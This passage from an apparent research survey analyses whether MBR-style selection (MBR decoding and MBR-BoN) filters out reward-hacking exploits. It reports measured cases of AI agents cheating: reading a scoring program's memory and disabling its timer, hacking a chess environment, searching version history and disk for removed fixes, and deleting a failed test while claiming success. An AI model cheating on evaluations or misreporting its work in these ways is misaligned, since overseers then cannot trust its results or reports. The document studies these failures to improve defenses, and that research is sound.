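| Structure embeddings | **75** | **78** | 96.1 | 78.8 | **74.4** |

The gains on the artificial pools are large, but the practical benefit is less certain. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so the increase from 76.3% to 90.0% amounts to about 11 more wins. That increase is also the largest among nine comparisons, and the same cutoff did slightly worse than standard MBR on conversations with several turns. If the improvement came from separating kinds of answer, it should be greatest on prompts with the most varied answers. Eikema and colleagues looked for this pattern and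 found no clear trend.

These changes help avoid compromises, but they also favor the largest group more strongly, which can make it harder for a rare approach to win. Suppose the last five answers in the router example are a third approach instead of a mixture, with a similarity of 0.3 to all the others. Under the standard utility, their proximity score is 0.27 below that of the steps. With the cutoff, the gap grows to about 0.41, so one of them would need a larger lead in proxy reward for MBR-BoN to select it.

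### Answers that become alike across runs

If a model gives one answer 50% of the time and two others 30% and 20%, people who each draw one sample will see all three. If each person instead gets the most common answer among 128 samples, about 99% will see the first. This isn't a bad choice for any single user, but the group loses almost all the variety in its answers.

Essays should show a milder version of this effect, because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and even the most central answer in a pool can be far from the center. The answers picked in different runs may therefore still differ considerably. If answers varied along only one dimension, picking the one nearest the average of 128 samples would cut the spread between runs to about 9% of the spread between single samples.

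No one appears to have published measurements of how similar the answers from repeated runs become under MBR decoding or MBR-BoN. A useful test would draw many separate pools of answers for each prompt and compare how similar the selected answers are, on average, under best-of-N, MBR decoding and MBR-BoN. The test should include best-of-N because it also narrows the output, toward whatever the reward model scores highest.

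The closest evidence comes from selecting several answers from the same pool. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues measured the word overlap between four selected translations, using BLEU to compare each one with the others. The table gives their German-to-English results, with quality measured against the human translation.

| Selection of four translations | Average quality | Best of the four | Overlap with one another |
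|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 27.1 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Beam search | 35.0 | 43.9 | 68.6 |
| Four highest MBR scores | **35.2** | 39.2 | 75.1 |
| Diverse MBR, penalty 0.1 | 34.7 | 41.9 | 61.8 |
| Diverse MBR, penalty 0.3 | 32.0 | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| Diverse MBR, penalty 1.0 | 20.6 | 33.4 | **15.5** |
| k-medoids MBR | 31.9 | **44.4** | 43.9 |

The translations with the highest MBR scores overlapped with each other more than twice as much as random samples did. For one headline, all four top-scoring translations were identical. Separate runs would each draw a new pool of samples, so their outputs could overlap more or less than this.

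Jinnai, Honda and colleagues propose two remedies, diverse MBR and k-medoids MBR. Diverse MBR adds up the proximity scores of the selected answers and subtracts a penalty for their similarity to one another. K-medoids MBR chooses four answers so that every member of the pool is close to at least one of them, which generalizes ordinary MBR decoding from one center to several.

A small penalty makes the translations more varied with little loss of quality. At a penalty of 0.1, overlap falls by 13 points and average quality by only 0.4. At 0.3, the four translations are almost as varied as random samples and still much better on average.

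Both methods return a set of answers, which suits a user who wants options. A system that must give one answer could pick one from the set at random. Its answers would then vary more between runs, but with k-medoids their expected quality would fall from 35.2 to 31.9. The tests covered translation, captions, short questions, simple sentences and summaries, and used only automatic scores. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work.

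Selecting for variety can also bring back outliers. For the same headline, which is about Munich, both remedies produced a translation that names the television series *Pretty Little Liars*. If the reward model is flawed, such an outlier could be an answer that exploits the flaw.

### Variety in the pool

MBR decoding makes its output less varied, yet it works better when the pool itself is varied. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, explain why by treating each sampled answer as a grader of the others. Let u* be the score a person would give a candidate, u_j its utility against sample j, and ū the average of those utilities. Then

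$$(\bar{u} - u^*)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(u_j - u^*)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(u_j - \bar{u})^2$$

The left side is the error of the average score. The first term on the right, called bias, is the average error of the individual scores. The second, diversity, is how much those scores differ. If the true score is 0.6 and two samples give 0.4 and 0.8, each is off by 0.2, but their average is right. If both give 0.4, the average is also off by 0.2.

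Scores that differ more from one another also tend to be less accurate individually, because the error and diversity terms share a component. As the individual errors approach zero, so does the disagreement that averaging could remove. Adding strange samples to the pool can therefore hurt accuracy if it raises the error term by more than the diversity term.

Kamigaito and colleagues tested this on two datasets each for translation, summarization and image captioning. They generated 64 candidates per input and scored them against 4 to 64 samples from each of five sampling methods. Results were generally better when the samples were more diverse. Samples from unrestricted sampling usually had the largest individual errors, but this method sometimes beat the more cautious ones because its samples disagreed more.

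The number of samples mattered much more for some tasks than for others. With unrestricted sampling, going from 4 to 64 graders raised the score on one captioning dataset from 42.9 to 48.6. On English-to-German translation, which was scored with a different measure, the same increase raised the score only from 85.7 to 85.9.

None of this makes the selected answers more varied. A diverse pool gives a better estimate of which answer is typical, which could make repeated runs agree more often. A developer who raises the sampling temperature to improve MBR decoding shouldn't expect users to see more variety.

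### Building a central answer

Picking one of the sampled answers is limiting when each has a different flaw. Tomov and colleagues avoid this with the combined lists described earlier, and they extend the idea to other structures.

For summaries, they turn each sample into a graph of facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and keep the facts that appear in at least half of the graphs. Across four language models, the combined graph had 11% to 17% fewer wrong or missing facts than the most central sample. Part of this gain arises because the method minimizes the same kind of error that the test counts. But the combined summaries also scored higher on a separate measure of factual consistency, for example 0.876 against 0.849 with Gemma-3-4B.

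For questions with uncertain outcomes, each sample assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the method averages these probabilities across samples. Averaging reduced the error, measured as KL divergence from the true probabilities, by 21% to 33% compared with the most central sample.

In translation, the method computes an ideal point in the embedding space but can't turn it back into a sentence, so it has to return the nearest sample. The same problem arises with most free text. Translation quality, as measured by COMET, was the same as with ordinary MBR decoding.

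Tomov and colleagues found the largest gains where the samples disagreed most. Combining samples helps if they contain different parts of a good answer, but the rule drops a correct fact that appears in only one of 20 samples. If three samples each name a different ocean as bordering the United States, and two are right, no ocean appears in at least half of the samples, so the combined answer is empty. An empty answer may be a sensible way to abstain, but it leaves out the two correct oceans.

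Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, average over approaches instead of answers. In a test on mathematics tutoring, they sampled 32 replies to a student and trained a small model to estimate the probability that each teaching strategy was the right one. An LLM judge rated every reply under every strategy, and they selected the reply with the highest average rating, weighted by those probabilities. A reply doesn't need to resemble the others to be selected. According to a separate reward model, the selected replies beat random samples 54.3% of the time.

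They also tried choosing the reply with the best rating under its least favorable plausible strategy, which lowered the win rate to 39.3%. The plausible strategies often included giving generic replies and simply telling the student the solution, so the rule favored replies that rated well under those strategies. This rule guards against a different risk from the MBR-BoN theorem, which concerns errors in the reward, but the result suggests that a rule designed to be safe in the worst case can produce bland answers.

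### Which tasks can afford the cost

Favoring typical answers loses the least in speech recognition, the subject of *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). Since there is one correct transcript, most differences between samples are errors. The same is largely true of short factual answers, although voting can repeat a common misconception. Translation allows more freedom in wording, but the meaning is fixed, and the central translations were much better on average than random ones.

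Favoring typical answers is more likely to do harm in dialogue and open-ended instructions, because a question, a suggestion and a joke may all be good replies while a mixture of them is not. Similar answers across runs probably hurt creative writing most. A user who asks for a story gets a competent one, but thousands of users may get nearly the same story. The experiments described here don't test this.

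MBR-BoN's regularizer is weaker when the sampled answers vary more, so it preserves somewhat more of the unusual answers but gives less protection against exploits.

In mathematical or scientific discovery, the valuable answer may appear in almost none of the samples, and preferring typical answers makes it less likely to be selected. If a program or proof checker can test the candidates, best-of-N can use that test as its reward and doesn't need the proximity score. Without such a test, a developer has to choose between missing rare discoveries and accepting more exploits, because both can look like outliers.

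## When exploits are common or look like honest answers

Favoring typical answers rejects some good ones, which could be worthwhile if it reliably kept exploits out. Under the outlier hypothesis, it does so only if exploits are rare in the pool and the utility function can distinguish them from honest answers. In recent tests of AI agents, exploits were not rare on some tasks, and a benchmark of reward-model errors shows how the utility function can fail to distinguish them.

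### A pool with two kinds of answer

A simple model, which goes beyond the published papers, shows how the two assumptions interact. Suppose a share q of the pool consists of exploits and the rest are honest answers. Two answers of the same kind have similarity a, and two answers of different kinds have a lower similarity b. If we leave out each answer's similarity to itself, the proximity scores are

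$$s_{\text{exploit}} = qa + (1-q)b, \qquad s_{\text{honest}} = (1-q)a + qb$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the exploits' advantage:

$$s_{\text{exploit}} - s_{\text{honest}} = (2q - 1)(a - b)$$

Self-similarity raises both scores by the same amount, (1 − a)/N, so the difference is exact for any pool size.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the advantage is −0.56 when exploits make up 10% of the pool, −0.14 at 40% and +0.14 at 60%. Once exploits are the majority, the regularizer favors them, and does so more strongly as β increases.

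The protection weakens well before that point. If the exploit leads the best honest answer by L in proxy reward, the earlier threshold for β becomes

$$\beta > \frac{L}{(1 - 2q)(a - b)}$$

For L = 0.8, β must exceed 1.4 at q = 10%, 5.7 at 40% and 57 at 49%.

The tipping point is 50% only if exploits resemble one another as closely as honest answers do. If exploits have a similarity of a_e to one another and honest answers a_h, then in a large pool the exploits become more central once their share exceeds

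$$q^{*} = \frac{a_h - b}{(a_h - b) + (a_e - b)}$$

With a_e = 0.95, a_h = 0.5 and b = 0.2, that share is 29%. An exploit that is nearly identical each time it appears can therefore be the most central answer even when most answers in the pool are honest but varied.

### How often models repeat an exploit

Most measurements of repeated exploits come from agents, which work through a task in many steps. A developer can apply best-of-N to an agent by running N attempts and keeping the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a test program instead of a reward model, but q can still stand for the share of attempts that cheat.

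In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the independent AI evaluator METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, by o3, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that measured the running time. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench partly because o3 could see the entire scoring function there.

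*Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, had similar results. In it, o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs of a training-optimization task, but in only 3 of 10 after the experimenter added an instruction about the situation. Even with so few runs, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat. o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to do so in 36% of 123 runs.

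The table applies the two-group formula to these rates, again assuming a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. Nobody has measured the actual similarities.

| Model and task | Source | Share of runs with cheating | Exploits' proximity advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one RE-Bench task | METR | 100% | No honest runs to compare |
| o3, chess | Ward | 88% | +0.53 |
| o3, task presented as helping scientists | METR | 70% (14 of 20) | +0.28 |
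| o1-preview, chess | Ward | 36% | −0.20 |
| o3, training task with added instruction | *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* | 30% (3 of 10) | −0.28 |

The problem extends beyond o3. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, several long tasks had no data left, which implies that every run on those tasks involved cheating. A selection rule can't help on such tasks because the pool contains no honest answers.

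These rates may also be too low. To check its methods, METR compared two ways of finding cheating on the same runs from an older model. The two methods found five cases in total, but only two of those cases showed up in both sets of results.

### Why an average rate says little about one pool

Most published rates are averages over many tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports averages over 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

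An average of 8% could mean that the model cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario. A pool of 64 runs would then contain at least one exploit 99.5% of the time, and best-of-N would nearly always return one if exploits scored highest. But exploits would be a small minority of the pool, so a proximity score could remove most of them.

But the same average could mean that the model always produces exploits in two scenarios and never in the other 23. Best-of-N, MBR decoding and MBR-BoN would then all return exploits in just those two. Choosing typical answers would therefore not help, although it would solve nearly the whole problem in the previous case.

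The evidence suggests that reward hacking is largely concentrated in certain types of task, as in METR's contrast between HCAST and RE-Bench. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classified 82.5% of solutions as reward hacking on tasks where the training and test data shared entities, but only 16.3% on a classification task with no real signal to find. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports far more reward hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, although it had only nine ambiguous problems.

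Some models cheat so often on average that exploits must be the majority on some tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's tests. To reach that average over 25 scenarios, the model must have cheated in more than half of its runs in at least seven scenarios.

Developers build such tests to tempt agents, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misreported their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. But the 2% average doesn't show whether that agent would do the same thing every time it ran that task.

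### Exploits among the successful runs

Runs that cheat can make up most of the successful runs even when they are a minority of all runs. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs involved cheating on tasks that take people eight hours or more.

Suppose that 80 of 100 runs fail honestly, 8 succeed honestly, and 12 cheat and pass the tests. Exploits are 12% of all runs but 60% of the passing runs. A vote among only the top-scoring runs, like the one Cobbe and colleagues used for math word problems, would favor the exploits if all 12 gave the same output.

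MBR-BoN does better in this example because failed honest attempts also count toward the proximity score. If honest programs resemble one another whether or not they work, the 80 failures make the 8 honest successes typical of the sample. All 20 passing runs have the same proxy reward, so even a very small β will select an honest one. This is probably the most favorable case for MBR-BoN, but it requires a utility function that separates honest code from cheating code.

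Failed attempts to cheat can also make successful exploits more likely to be chosen. METR found that many of o3's attempts to cheat failed. These attempts have low scores, but if they look like the successful exploits, they raise the exploits' proximity scores.

### Errors that samples share

Samples from one model are statistically independent, but they all come from the same training, so a shortcut the model has learned can recur across them, and a larger pool won't correct it. If 60% of a model's answers to a task are exploits, exploits are the majority in about 99% of pools of 128. At 40%, they are the majority in about 14% of pools of 16 and in under 1% of pools of 128. As with voting on hard problems, drawing more samples therefore helps only when exploits are a minority of the model's answers.

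In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran coding agents on 20 hard tasks, three times each, after removing the correct fixes from the environment. Many agents still searched for the fixes, first in the project's version history, then in its raw storage, then across the rest of the disk. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks, and different models used similar sequences of commands. Three runs are too few to estimate how often one model repeats an attempt, but the similar commands suggest that cheating attempts may closely resemble one another. If so, exploits could become the most central answers even when they make up well under half of all answers.

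Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during reinforcement learning, in environments where the answer was available. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed several small models through such training. Cheating set in as the true reward leveled off in some models and fell in others.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how a rare exploit can become common. With a KL penalty of weight τ, ideal training produces the distribution

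$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\tau}$$

where π_ref is the model before training. This multiplies an exploit's odds against an ordinary answer by e^(L/τ), where L is again its lead in reward. If an exploit appears once in a thousand samples and its lead is 7τ, its share after training is about 52%.

If a developer then uses the trained model as the reference policy for MBR-BoN, the exploit is no longer an outlier. If the reward model used for selection shares the flaw, the exploit also gets the highest proxy reward. The outlier hypothesis is therefore most plausible for models that haven't been heavily optimized against a similar reward.

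### Exploits that are almost copies

Rare exploits can also escape if they closely resemble honest answers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and an exploit that contains one deliberate flaw. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add the flaw, keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other pairs come from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

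Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models scored the sound answer higher than the exploit, for six of the 13 kinds of flaw. Guessing would give 50%.

| Flaw in the exploit | Length relative to sound answer | Worst model (%) | Best model (%) | Average of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes hedges such as "likely" | 0.995 | 21.4 | 77.1 | 60.0 |
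| Omits part of a legal test | 1.005 | 45.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 |
| Adds real citations that don't support the point | 1.001 | 46.3 | 95.5 | 70.5 |
| Cites invented cases | 1.056 | 33.9 | 98.4 | 76.8 |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 1.006 | 87.1 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Answers a related but different prompt | Not reported | 44.8 | 90.3 | 66.5 |

The reward models did worst on missing hedges. Deleting "likely" or "in most cases" turns a qualified legal conclusion into a certain one, and the 3-billion-parameter model GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the sound answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs. The models did better on another small edit, reversing the burden of proof. All eight usually scored the sound answer higher, and six did so every time.

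A proximity score should help with some of these flaws more than others. An answer to a different prompt usually covers different content, so its embedding should be far from the rest of the pool. RM-Mistral-7B, the most accurate proxy in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, scored the sound answer above such an exploit only 45% of the time, so a proximity score might correct many of its errors. When the flaw was a missing hedge, it scored the sound answer higher 57% of the time, but the two texts are nearly the same, so a proximity score should help less.

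Liu and colleagues didn't measure embedding similarity, but their formula implies that exploits that closely resemble honest answers would be penalized very little. Suppose answers of the same kind have a similarity of 0.95 and answers of different kinds 0.94. Even if exploits are only 10% of the pool, their average similarity to the pool is just 0.008 lower than that of honest answers, so β would have to exceed 100 to overcome a lead of 0.8 in proxy reward. The theorem also doesn't cover such pairs unless β is very large.

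In some pools, the sound answer is unusual. If 70% of the sampled answers leave out a necessary hedge, the proximity score slightly favors answers without it.

### Why an embedding barely registers a missing hedge

The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 represents a text by averaging vectors for its word pieces. Removing three one-word hedges from a 200-word answer deletes about 1.5% of the words. The vectors of the remaining words can shift slightly, because each depends on context, but the answer's subject, vocabulary and structure stay the same.

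Retraining the embedding model to handle negation may make this problem worse. When Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2, they trained it to place each sentence far from its negated versions and close to its hedged ones. For example, "I will go to school" should end up close to "I will probably go to school" and far from "I will not go to school". That makes sense for search, where hedged and unhedged sentences are relevant to the same question. But it teaches the model to ignore the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, which is the difference that matters when an exploit removes a hedge.

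One of the tests they used has the same flaw. It assigns the highest possible target similarity to a statement from a medical paper and a hedged version of that statement, so a model can score well without detecting hedges.

Strong expressions of doubt are easier to detect than much milder ones such as "likely" and "generally". After the retraining, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and a sentence saying there is not enough evidence for it fell from 0.72 to 0.58, but the second sentence is close to a denial.

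A language model that reads both texts together may detect more of the differences between them. On NevIR, the search benchmark built around negation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74.0% without special training, well above all-mpnet-base-v2 even after its retraining. This suggests an LLM judge could be a better utility function for comparing near-copies, but NevIR doesn't test hedges.

### Repairing the reward model instead

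For near-copies, correcting the reward model is more direct than adding a similarity score. Liu and colleagues do this without retraining. Their reward models compute a score as the dot product of a weight vector w and the model's internal representation of the answer. HARVE, their method, takes pairs in which the reward model preferred the exploit and computes the average change in representation from the sound answer to the exploit. It does this for each of the three or four kinds of flaw on which the reward model did worst, then removes those directions from the weights:

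$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here P projects a vector onto the space spanned by the directions, and α sets the strength of the correction.

With HARVE, the sound answer scored higher in more of the pairs that tested the targeted flaws, an average increase of 21.1 percentage points. For GRM-Llama-3.2, the share rose from 46.5% to 82.9%, but the correction also lowered that model's accuracy on difficult mathematics comparisons from 36.2% to 28.9%. HARVE requires examples of each kind of exploit, while a proximity score doesn't. Liu and colleagues didn't test the corrected reward models in best-of-N.

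### Faults that closeness to the model cannot fix

Some of the exploits that a proximity score fails to remove are already common in the reference policy's answers. If 60% of that policy's answers to a prompt are exploits, most users who receive a single sample already get one. Any rule that keeps the output close to the reference policy inherits that fault. Caution, the penalty on unfamiliar answers, also inherits it because Yu and colleagues train its predictor on the language model's own samples. If many of those samples contain an exploit, the predictor learns to treat it as familiar.

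The remedy has to change the reference policy, through training or the prompt. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, but the instruction added in the replication cut cheating from 10 of 10 runs to 3. At that rate, most answers are honest, so a proximity score could then help remove the remaining exploits.

When most answers are exploits, MBR decoding returns an exploit more often than plain sampling does. If 60% of answers are exploits, a random sample is honest 40% of the time, but MBR decoding over 128 samples returns an exploit about 99% of the time. MBR-BoN does no worse than best-of-N if the exploits have the highest proxy rewards, since best-of-N returns an exploit anyway. It does worse when an honest answer has the highest proxy reward by a narrow margin. At β = 3, with the similarities used above, a 60% majority gives exploits a bonus of 0.42 points, which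 is enough to outweigh a small lead for the honest answer.

The near-copy problem may also be less common than the benchmark suggests. GPT-5-mini wrote the benchmark's exploits under instructions to preserve everything except the flaw. Independent samples usually differ in wording, structure and detail as well, so the pool may contain few exploits nearly identical to a sound answer. Penalizing unusual answers can work well when exploits differ from ordinary ones, as caution's gain on GSM8K showed. No published study of MBR-BoN reports what share of the exploits in real pools are outliers.
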